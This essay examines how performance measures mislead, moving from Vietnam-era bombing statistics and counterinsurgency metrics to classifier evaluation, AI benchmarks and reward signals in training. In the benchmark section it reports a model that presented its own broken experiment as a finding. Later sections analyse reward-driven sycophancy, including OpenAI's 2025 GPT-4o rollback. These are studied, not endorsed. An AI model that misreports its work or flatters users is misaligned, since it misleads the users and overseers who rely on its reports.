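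The invasion does not prove that the bombing achieved nothing. Colonel Herman Gilster, an Air Force operations analyst during the war, later argued that the flow of supplies had peaked in 1969–70 and then fallen sharply. He suggested that North Vietnam might have attacked in 1972 because its stocks in the South were about to run too low. Nalty reports this argument but concludes that the campaign only inconvenienced the enemy.

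### Effects-based operations

After Vietnam, the US military lost interest in scoring operations. For the rest of the Cold War it mostly compared its forces with those of the Soviet Union, and the two never fought a war that tested the comparison. Interest revived in the 1990s with cheap computing and a doctrine called effects-based operations. Planners would choose the effect they wanted, map the enemy as a system of connected parts, and target the parts whose loss should produce that effect. Mushen and Schroden explain that measures of both performance and effectiveness were supposed to follow from this map.

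The scheme depends on a reliable map, and an electricity grid is easier to map than an insurgency. In Iraq, staffs tracked indicators such as the number and quality of Iraqi troops, and some took weighted averages of them. Around 2007, "stoplight" charts in red, amber and green became common. A central database collected reports from across the country, but it filled with duplicates and errors, and a separate team had to clean it every week.

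In 2008 General James Mattis, who headed the command that developed joint doctrine, ordered his staff to stop using effects-based operations. He argued that war has too many variables, and the enemy is too clever, for anyone to predict the outcome of an action accurately. He did not supply another method, and staffs in Afghanistan had to improvise. In early 2009 they set up an assessment group at the coalition's headquarters. The group began with weighted averages, and its head was soon quoted as saying that their metrics "suck."

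Each new commander in Afghanistan changed the assessment system. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal gave more weight to the judgement of officers in the field. General David Petraeus returned to mostly quantitative measures in 2010, which his staff displayed on a scale from red to green. General John Allen, dissatisfied with the lack of context, had the assessment group start again in late 2011. The group replaced most of the scores with written answers to a few strategic questions and agreed descriptions of each level of progress. The headquarters dropped those descriptions in 2013. After these changes, it would have been hard to find a scale that covered both 2009 and 2013.

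Lower-level units kept working toward whatever their superiors noticed. *Measuring Performance and Effectiveness in Irregular Warfare* (Sotire, 2009), a paper by a Marine officer at the Naval War College, describes how detainee numbers were used in Iraq. Troops detained thousands of people in raids in 2003, often at night and in front of their families, and some units detained suspects' relatives to draw the suspects out. The number of detainees looked like progress, but the raids turned neutral families against the coalition.

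Sotire also cites Anbar province in 2006, where commanders valued the number of weapons caches that troops found. Searches for caches increased, but so did enemy attacks. This is weaker evidence than the detainee case because the attack figures covered all of Iraq, and attacks might have risen even faster without the searches. Still, the example shows why counting caches was not enough on its own. The enemy had an almost unlimited supply of weapons, so finding more of them did not necessarily leave it with too few.

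### The dispute over scores

By 2012 many assessment specialists thought their work was failing. Schroden attended a meeting of these specialists that November and found similar frustration at every level of command, but they disagreed about the cause.

Connable made the broadest criticism, in a 2012 RAND study comparing assessment in Vietnam and Afghanistan. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Why Do We Often Fail to Correctly Measure Success in Wars?*, he found that centralised assessment relied too heavily on aggregated figures that were often inaccurate and misleading. He proposed "contextual assessment", which would take account of the conditions of a counterinsurgency and of what commanders and policymakers need. Stephen Downes-Martin argued in the *Naval War College Review* in 2011 that the mathematics of US and NATO doctrine oversimplified counterinsurgency and assumed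 an ability to model such wars that nobody had. Schroden, in the same journal, agreed that theory and doctrine were flawed, but added that the military had not trained the people who produced or read assessments.

An average of colour ratings depends on arbitrary scores, because the colours rank districts without showing how much better green is than amber. Suppose a staff scores red as 1, amber as 2 and green as 3. A province with one red district and one green district averages 2, the same as a province with two amber districts. If the staff scores green as 5 instead, the first province averages 3 and moves ahead, though nothing has changed on the ground. Thresholds also lose information. If red means more than 20 attacks a month, a district that falls from 60 attacks to 21 stays red, while one that falls from 21 to 20 turns amber.

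This is a decisive objection to averaging the colours, but it doesn't discredit the underlying counts. It also doesn't help a commander who has to compare 50 districts before deciding where to send a battalion. Defenders of measurement argue from that need. Sotire calls the two kinds of measure invaluable despite the harm he describes, because they help commanders diagnose problems and adjust tactics. Others, including the economist Ethan Kapstein in 2011, argued that the military simply had not found the right metrics. Even the critics mostly want a different form of assessment. According to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Connable's study, nobody disputes the importance of assessing a war.

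Written judgement can also be as uninformative as a score. Westmoreland's report described the morale and fighting spirit of some South Vietnamese units as good, without giving evidence or explaining what "good" meant. A number at least gives a sceptic something to check, as the truck claims did. Mushen and Schroden regard a commander's judgement as necessary but not sufficient, partly because politicians expect figures to support it. They also observe that some commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan chose measures to support the message they wanted to send home. This would be harder with a shared scale that stayed in place when commanders changed. That seems a better argument for common measures than the hope of finding a perfect one.

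Some evidence suggests that local measures can work. In Anbar, Schroden helped Marine analysts track the ratio of attacks started by coalition forces to attacks started by insurgents. It rested on the theory that initiative is one of the few advantages insurgents have over a stronger force, so a rising ratio should mean that they are losing it. The analysts also tracked tips from civilians, who risked retaliation by giving them. Commanders found both measures useful, but their approval is a modest test, and one of the people reporting it helped design the measures. A unit told to raise the ratio could do so by launching pointless raids. Still, each measure had a stated reason behind it, and the staff using it was close enough to the district to notice if that reason stopped holding.

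### What stands in the way

People who say that effectiveness "can't be measured" in such wars may have any of several obstacles in mind, and the remedies differ.

One difficulty is knowing what caused an outcome. North Vietnam launched no large offensive in the South in the spring of 1971, and Momyer called this the measure of the bombing's effectiveness. A Pentagon review group thought the enemy might have been short of supplies, or might have had plenty and been waiting for the Americans to leave. The US attack into Cambodia in 1970 and a South Vietnamese attack on the Trail in early 1971 could also have disrupted North Vietnam's plans. The convoy analysts had compared days with air cover to days without it, but no similar comparison was possible for the bombing because there was only one Trail and the Air Force bombed it every dry season.

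Delay made this worse, because crews reported trucks every night but supplies could sit in a depot for months before anyone fired them. The clearest test of the campaign was the invasion, which came about three and a half years after the campaign began. In the meantime, the only figures available in time to guide the next night's flying were counts of sensor signals, sorties and trucks.

The North Vietnamese also learned from the measures. American fighter-bombers returned to base late in the afternoon, in time for their ground crews to change shifts, while the slow gunships waited for full darkness. In the last dry season, 1971–72, North Vietnamese drivers ran convoys between those times. By early 1973, engineers had grown and woven so much cover over the roads that a truck driving the length of the Trail was in the open only at river crossings. A North Vietnamese general said that his side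 could tell when aircraft were dropping sensors, and that once it knew roughly where they were, it could destroy them, avoid them or play them recordings of trucks. A quiet sensor might therefore mean that the road was empty, the sensor was broken or a deception had succeeded.

Falsified data is a separate problem, because the others can all occur even when the staff is honest. In Blanken and Lepore's model, soldiers change what they do to satisfy a metric, but in Vietnam some changed only what they reported. One commander suspected that the airmen who directed strikes were telling their superiors what they wanted to hear. Connable describes how Congressman Paul McCloskey visited the US headquarters and found officers stressing favourable figures and hiding others, such as the South Vietnamese army's desertion rate. Audits can reduce such misreporting, and the gunship videos were a reasonable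 attempt at an audit.

An audit cannot settle a disagreement about the aim. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed more than 100 generals who had served in Vietnam or been involved in the war, and their main complaint was a lack of clear strategic guidance. The bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail had several possible aims, and the same figures for trucks and tonnages are consistent with a different verdict on each. If the bombing was meant to persuade North Vietnam to give up, it failed. If it was meant to limit the scale of the fighting, it may have succeeded a little. President Nixon also used it to protect American troops while they withdrew. The case for the bombing is strongest by that standard, because the great offensive came only after most of the troops had gone home.

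### Wrong measures, bad data or a wrong strategy

The case for blaming the measures is strongest where a unit succeeded by its own figures but made matters worse. The detainee counts in Iraq are the clearest example. They were probably accurate enough, and the broader aim of weakening the insurgency was sensible, but arresting more people was a poor way to pursue it. On the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the Air Force concentrated for years on trucks, which North Vietnam's allies replaced, and only near the end tried seriously to attack the troops walking south. White (2017), in *Learning from the Struggle to Assess Counterinsurgency and Stabilization Operations in Afghanistan*, offers the general explanation that US assessment practices were built for conventional wars, in which defeating the enemy's army is treated as the decisive step to victory.

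Looking back in 1985, Thayer mostly blamed the figures and their analysis, and he still believed that systems analysis could work in a counterinsurgency. The inflated body counts and the unconfirmed half of the gunships' claims support his view. So does his own calculation of what moved down the Trail, which used ordinary quantitative methods and showed the weakness of the bombing better than any narrative report. But accurate truck counts would not have made the campaign succeed, because even if every claim for 1970–71 had been true, North Vietnam would still have been able to invade a year later.

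The best evidence that the strategy was at fault is what happened when it changed. Until 1972 North Vietnam decided how much fighting to do in the South, so it could wait whenever supplies were short. After it invaded that year, its army fought continuously and used up supplies quickly. When the United States mined its ports and bombed its railways, each lost shipment mattered more. Nalty concludes that bombing supply lines could not succeed unless ground fighting was wearing the enemy down at the same time. Mushen and Schroden similarly call the body count a product of a failed strategic model. They think the search for the "right" metrics for failing strategies recurred in Iraq and Afghanistan.

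For Vietnam, this last reading seems the most convincing, with bad data making the failure harder to see. For the detainees and perhaps the caches in Iraq, the measures themselves were more at fault. Afghanistan is harder to judge because the coalition changed its measures so often that none was used for long.

A measure can help someone recognise a bad strategy, though it cannot repair one. The attrition strategy depended on a testable prediction that enemy losses would overtake replacements, and honest counts of both would have tested it. The bombing of the Trail rested on a vaguer prediction. The Pentagon review group found that it could not measure how much the bombing had destroyed, how long it had delayed deliveries or what difference this had made to the enemy, but it recommended that the bombing continue.

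## When the more accurate system is the less useful one

US intelligence agencies collect far more reports and images than their analysts can read, so they want software that picks out the ones worth reading. Developers often describe such software by its accuracy, the share of items it labels correctly. They can test it on thousands of items whose correct labels they already know, so the figure is much more reliable than the Air Force's truck claims in Laos. But the more accurate of two systems can still be the less useful one, even if both accuracy figures are correct.

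### Recall, specificity, precision and accuracy

Suppose an analyst receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are useful. The analyst's agency can choose between two binary classifiers, which are systems that mark each report as useful or not useful. System A flags 30 reports as useful and System B flags 100.

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Useful reports flagged (true positives) | 20 | 45 |
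| Useless reports flagged (false positives) | 10 | 55 |
| Useful reports missed (false negatives) | 30 | 5 |
| Useless reports left unflagged (true negatives) | 940 | 895 |

Engineers turn these counts into several measures of performance.

| Measure | Definition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the useful reports that the system flags | 20/50 = 40% | 45/50 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of the useless reports that it leaves unflagged | 940/950 = 99% | 895/950 = 94% |
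| Precision | Share of the flagged reports that are useful | 20/30 = 67% | 45/100 = 45% |
| Accuracy | Share of all reports that it labels correctly | 960/1,000 = 96% | 940/1,000 = 94% |

System A is not necessarily the better system just because it leads on every measure except recall. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a RAND report by Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), explains that a classifier can do well on useful items and badly on useless ones, or the reverse. Fully describing its performance therefore takes two numbers. Ranking classifiers by a single number means deciding, perhaps without noticing, how many false alarms are as bad as one missed item.

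A buyer who ranks systems by accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Ish and colleagues give the example of a system that warns a military base of missile attacks. A false alarm interrupts the base's work, while a missed attack can kill people. Attacks are also rare, so the system can reach a high accuracy mostly by raising no alarm on days without an attack. Similarly, a system that never flagged any of the 1,000 reports would be 95% accurate, which is better than System B.

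Other single figures favour System B. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is 69% for A and 92% for B. These figures give more weight to the rare useful reports, but they don't measure what the agency would gain. Nobody can work out from a 0.1 rise in the F1 score how much better informed an analyst would be.

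A more direct approach is to put a value on each of the four results and choose the system with the highest average value. This suits an advertiser, who knows what an advertisement costs and how much profit a sale brings. It doesn't suit the missile warning, because disrupted work and lost lives have no common unit.

### How much the analyst can read

Ish and colleagues treat the analyst's reading time as fixed and ask how many useful items the analyst will find in that time, so they don't have to assign a value to a missed report. Their model assumes that more items arrive than the analyst can read, and that the analyst cannot tell which are useful without reading them. The analyst reads the flagged items first, in random order, and then picks at random from the rest.

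If the analyst reads M items and the system has flagged F of them, the expected number of useful items found is:

- precision × M, if M is no larger than F
- useful items flagged + (M − F) × the share of unflagged items that are useful, if M is larger than F

System A leaves 970 reports unflagged, and 30 of them (about 3%) are useful. System B leaves 900 unflagged, and 5 of them (about 0.6%) are useful. The table shows how many useful reports the analyst should expect to find.

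| Reports the analyst can read | Without a system | With System A | With System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| 45 | 2.3 | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 22.2 | 45.0 |
| 300 | 15.0 | 28.4 | 46.1 |

An analyst who can read 100 reports finds about 22 useful ones with System A and 45 with System B. System A flags only 30 reports, so the other 70 are random picks, which yield only about two more useful ones. An analyst who has time for only 20 reports never reaches the end of either system's list, so only precision matters, and the analyst finds about 13 useful reports with System A and 9 with System B. The two systems are about equal for an analyst who reads 45 reports.

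No single figure was enough for the agency to decide which system to buy, because the right choice depends on how many reports the analyst reads, and testing the software alone would not show that. System B is better for an analyst who reads 100 reports, even though System A has higher accuracy and precision, while System A is better for one who reads 20, despite System B's higher recall, F1 score and balanced accuracy.

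Ish and colleagues give a more one-sided demonstration. An imaginary analyst receives 10,000 images a day, 10 of them useful, and has time to look at 100. Without help, the analyst would find one useful image every ten days.

| | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Useful images found in 100 viewed | Images viewed to match the unaided analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 62% | 98% | 98% | 3 | 3.3 |
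| System 2 | 10% | 99% | 99% | 1 | 10 |

System 2 is more accurate because it raises about 100 false alarms a day, while System 1 raises about 200. System 2 also misses nine of the ten useful images, but this hardly affects its accuracy, because missing all ten would lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point. System 1 has higher recall and higher precision, so the analyst finds more useful images with it, however many images they view, short of all 10,000.

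The last two columns also show that the agency can choose how to use a good system. With System 1, the analyst can keep viewing 100 images a day and find 30 times as many useful ones, or view only about three images a day and still find a useful one every ten days, as before. The software's performance is the same in both cases, but the agency would report a large gain in intelligence in the first and a large saving in time in the second.

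### Moving the threshold

Many classifiers give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that engineers can change. A spam filter might give a crude phishing email 0.99 and a more careful one 0.55. It would catch both with a threshold of 0.5 but only the first with a threshold of 0.6. Lowering the threshold raises recall and lowers specificity. Systems A and B could even be the same software with different thresholds.

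Ish and colleagues show that, under a fairly mild mathematical condition, the best threshold flags exactly as many items as the analyst can read. If the system flags more, the analyst wastes time on some of the weaker candidates. If it flags fewer, the analyst finishes the list early and has to search the rest without help. So if a budget cut halves the reading time, somebody should raise the threshold, even though the software and the reports haven't changed.

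This also slightly weakens the example of Systems A and B. If System B showed its scores, an analyst with time for 20 reports could read the 20 highest-scoring ones instead of picking at random from 100. Those 20 might well contain more useful reports than System A's. The reversal in the table therefore comes partly from reducing a score to a yes or no. Showing the scores would not always remove it, though, because one system can be better at choosing the first 20 reports and another at choosing the first 100.

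### What counts as useful

The model gives every useful report the same value, though in practice one may be vital and another merely informative. If the only warning of an attack is among the five reports that System B misses, the 45 it flags will do little to make up for it. The model also leaves out what analysts can tell from a report's title or source, and the fact that some reports take longer to read than others. Ish and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and add that the model fits daily batches of reports better than alarms that can sound at any moment.

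A harder problem is that "useful" is almost certainly a proxy for how much a report adds to the security of the United States. The system's designers can't label thousands of reports by that contribution, so they need a label they can obtain, such as whether an analyst rated a report as helpful. The number of useful reports found is a good measure of effectiveness for the analyst's desk, but it is a measure of performance for an official responsible for preventing attacks. The share of targets detected by a night-vision device was likewise a measure of performance for a campaign commander.

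This calculation can't be done for some kinds of software. Ish and colleagues could extend much of their reasoning to systems that decide where to point a camera or send a drone, because those also use a limited resource. They could not extend it to systems that translate and summarise intercepted messages. An error in a translation or summary may lead a policymaker to misunderstand the world, and estimating the damage would require knowing how much intelligence helps in general.

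The performance figures can be wrong too. A system that labels 72 of 100 test images correctly might be only 67.5% accurate on millions, because it made a few lucky guesses in the test. The risk of a wrong figure grows when a buyer looks at many at once. If a system identifies ten types of tank, and each accuracy figure has a 95% chance of being within its stated margin of error, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one figure is outside its margin. A larger test would not help if the enemy fielded a new tank that was in none of the test images.

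### Predicting well and deciding well

Whether the software flags a report doesn't affect how useful the report is, but officials usually make predictions about people in order to change what happens. For example, a school wants to know which pupils are likely to drop out so that it can keep them in school.

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It calculated a risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, using more than 40 pieces of information about each. The department said the predictions could lead to interventions that kept pupils in school. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which draws partly on work by Perdomo and colleagues, schools received no guidance on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response.

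Without those records, the department would have known its graduation rates but not whether staff had acted on the scores, so it would have had trouble interpreting the rates. If a school's rate did not improve, the staff might have ignored the scores, already known which pupils were struggling, or offered help that did not work. A more accurate score would not have fixed any of these problems.

*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental work by Faria and colleagues from 2017, which suggested that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Those are outcomes for pupils, so they are much better evidence that a system helps than a high accuracy score is, although pupils who pass more courses may still not graduate. The benefit need not come from better prediction, since a school could also send warnings without machine learning, whenever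 a pupil's average grade fell below a certain level.

A good prediction affects a decision only if the person deciding pays attention to it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers on people who make decisions with the help of AI. It includes studies of how well people decided or how they experienced the help, and leaves out work that only tried to improve the model. Many of the studies used tasks based on real decisions, such as bail or medical diagnosis, but others had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens or count jellybeans in a picture. These artificial tasks let researchers control the conditions, but the results may not apply in a court or a hospital.

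### Accurate predictions that do harm

A prediction can also become more accurate because the decision based on it was bad. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited.

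Some invented figures make the effect clear. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones.

| Tumour growth | Survive six months with radiotherapy | Survive six months without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

When the hospital treated everyone, 100 of the 200 patients survived for six months. Under the new policy, only 80 do. Doctors often judge such a model by its discrimination, which is how well it separates patients who survive from those who don't. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better prediction than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, which makes the model look better, because patients it predicted would die now die more often.

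A model's measured performance can also fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and doctors use a model to find and treat the high-risk group. If treatment halves that group's risk, the total number of heart attacks falls from 40 to 25. But the AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

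van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects. Harmful models with improved discrimination appeared under quite ordinary conditions, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. A model's accuracy on past patients was no protection. In their proofs, what decided whether patients came to harm was who gained or lost treatment and what the treatment did for them.

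They also examined calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. A calibration check would reveal a change at the radiotherapy hospital, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But it would also flag the heart attack model, which predicts a 30% risk for patients whose risk is now 15%. So a loss of calibration shows that something has changed, but not whether patients are better off.

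van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model in their setting stays well calibrated after doctors start to use it, it hasn't changed any patient group's outcomes. Either the doctors treat the same people as before, or they have changed the treatment only of people for whom it makes no difference. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

This conclusion seems too strong, and the paper's own radiotherapy example shows why. Suppose the hospital had instead stopped treating the slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed the same in both groups, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them, which was the purpose of the policy. The theorem is about the outcome the model predicts, but a decision can have other consequences that matter.

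The proofs cover a simple case with two groups of patients, in which doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was introduced. In this case, a hospital can tell whether the model did harm if it knows the old policy, whether the AUC rose or fell, and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. Real doctors treat some patients and not others, so this method may not work in practice. Comparing outcomes before and after the model was introduced is also weak evidence, because other things may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that gives randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. The hospital could then learn whether the model helped without calculating its accuracy.

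### Benchmarks and real work

General-purpose AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT do far more than sort items into two groups, but buyers compare them in a similar way, by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on it in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score soon afterwards.

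Epoch also tested six models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met that standard, including the two at the top of the index.

A month earlier, the previous versions of both models had averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this figure is the share of grading criteria a model met. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it, so the figure does not mean that the models could do 65% of the work. The models may also have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented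 these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A grader could give credit for the sound parts of that experiment, but anyone who relied on its conclusion would have been misled.

Partial credit can make a model look much closer to producing finished work than it is. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 90%, but it meets all 20 on only 12% of tasks. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks from four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. The model has to work from thousands of files, including emails and meeting transcripts. In *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5, an earlier Claude model, met a higher share of the criteria than any other model but met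 all of them on only 3% of tasks. The stronger models' mistakes were harder to notice. For example, they missed details that were apparent only from several files together, which a person checking the work might easily miss too.

By the same arithmetic, useful work can increase suddenly. If the model in the 20-criterion example improved from 90% to 98% on each criterion, its average score would rise by only 8 points, but the share of tasks it completed fully would rise from 12% to 67%. Hong and colleagues saw this happen with one of Epoch's tasks, basic chart-making. They removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it.

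### Would the maintainer merge it?

In open-source software, anyone can propose a change, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Their decision is a natural standard for finished work. Older coding benchmarks mostly checked whether a proposed change passed automatic tests. Maintainers may still reject a change that passes, for example because it alters unrelated parts of the program or ignores the project's style.

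The coding company Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark around the maintainers' decision. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what they would accept. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines tests hidden from the model with criteria written by the maintainers. OpenAI used FrontierCode 2.0 to compare two models it launched in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task.

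A benchmark of this kind is itself a classifier, because it sorts code changes into acceptable and unacceptable. Its false positives are the bad changes it passes. Cognition reports that the first version's false positive rate is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. A lower rate makes a high score better evidence that the code is worth having. But the score covers only one step in the work, since maintainers can merge well-written code for a feature that nobody uses.

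### How far benchmark scores track useful work

The order of the leading models depends on the test. Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead on tests of professional work, according to OpenAI results reported by IBTimes UK. Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of assignments with several steps, at about 5% of the cost per task. Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks, so the two scores are not quite comparable. On a legal benchmark where a serious factual error means a score of zero, Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable.

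A law firm could therefore have good reason to choose GPT-6.2 Astra over the model that holds the record. But the cost figures cover only the fee for using the model. If a lawyer has to spend an hour finding and correcting mistakes, that hour may cost more than the fee, so the cheaper model is not necessarily the more efficient choice.

Users' opinions are another, less systematic source of evidence. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback on it was negative. People who write about a new model are not a random sample of its users, but this weakness could easily not show up in benchmark scores, because benchmark tasks usually state exactly what they require.

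Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Some of the best-known forecasts extrapolate from how long a task models can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. Naam compares these forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in practice. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam's explanation is that test designers favour tasks a computer can grade, which tend to be tidier than real ones. Staff may also give a better model harder or vaguer tasks than they gave the last one, which would make progress look slower than it was.

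Benchmark scores are still informative. In October 2025 the best AI agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects, as Jones reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (2025). A year later Epoch was handing part of a routine job to a model. Epoch's tasks differ from the freelance projects, so the percentages are not comparable, but benchmark scores also rose steeply over that period. The index also correctly identified strong models in October, when GPT-6 Astra held the record and shared first place on Epoch's own tasks.

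Benchmarks seem to be a good guide to large differences between models but a poor guide to small ones. Models from a much later generation are better at nearly everything, so almost any sensible test will rank them above earlier ones. Two leading models released in the same month may have similar total scores but quite different strengths, so which one scores higher depends on the tasks in the test. Morse and Kimball applied a similar rule to wartime tactics, ignoring differences smaller than a factor of about three. An office choosing between the top two models would learn more from trying both on a week of its own work than from a gap of a few points on an index.

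## Systems that learn from measurable feedback

When engineers train a system on a poor measure of performance, the system changes to fit that measure. A buyer who ranks finished systems by the same measure may pick the worse one, but the systems stay the same. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a signal, adjusts and repeats.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the version behind ChatGPT. The company takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text, trains it on examples of ideal responses, and then runs this loop:

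1. The model receives a prompt and writes responses to it.
2. Reward signals from several sources rate each response.
3. Training adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model receives more prompts.

The signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users, and engineers decide how much weight each one gets. Together they serve as a measure of performance. They have to arrive quickly because the loop runs many times. The outcome usually comes later and may go unrecorded. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash may press the thumbs-up button within seconds, but probably won't return a month later to report whether the rash cleared up.

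### A system tuned to likes

Suppose a company runs a support chatbot that can answer in two styles. Style A is warm and confident. Users like 60% of its answers, and it solves 40% of their problems. In style B, the chatbot asks more questions and sometimes tells users they have made a mistake. Users like 50% of its answers, but it solves 70% of their problems. The company wants to solve problems, but it trains the chatbot on likes.

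In a simple version of the loop, each round of training multiplies each style's share of the answers by the rate at which users like it, then rescales the two shares to add up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | Answers in style A | Answers liked | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 86% | 59% | 44% |
| 20 | 97% | 60% | 41% |

The chatbot settles on style A. A manager who saw only the likes would report steady progress, while the share of problems solved fell by 14 percentage points.

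The company could add solved problems to the signal. If they carry weight w and likes carry the rest, the two styles score:

- Style A: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.6 − 0.2w
- Style B: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.7w = 0.5 + 0.2w

Style B wins once w exceeds 0.25, so the company does not need a signal based entirely on outcomes. But the calculation assumes the company knows the outcome of every conversation. If it learns the outcome of only one in five and counts the others as unsolved, w has to exceed 0.625. The company could instead leave out conversations with no known outcome, but users who report back may differ from those who don't.

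The threshold also depends on which styles training can produce. Suppose it produces a style C that flatters users, who like 75% of its answers though it solves only 20% of their problems. With w at 0.3, style B beats style A by 0.56 to 0.54, but style C scores 0.585. The company would need a weight above one-third for style B to score highest. A real language model can vary its answers in far more than three ways, so a weight that works for the styles engineers have seen may fail for one they haven't.

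### The over-agreeable update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The support chatbot could fail in the same way even if its older signal were kept. If solved problems had a weight of 0.3, style B would score higher than style A. If a new signal based on likes then took up a quarter of the total weight, the weight on solved problems would fall to 0.225, and style A would score higher.

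OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up data. The company also suspected that the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model through its standard tests and then an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The results of both looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and the company launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

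The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI had added users' ratings to the training signal and then checked the result partly with users' ratings. A model that had learned to please people would likely do well on such a test. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of the training signal.

By that Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

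### Objectives that leave something out

The chatbot goes wrong because its feedback signal leaves out something the company wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that, under some conditions, any such omission eventually does harm, however well the designer chooses what to include.

In one model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine has an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The machine keeps changing the world to raise its objective. If it reaches a point where it can raise the objective no further, every attribute left out of the objective will be at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further and spend the freed resources on one that the objective includes.

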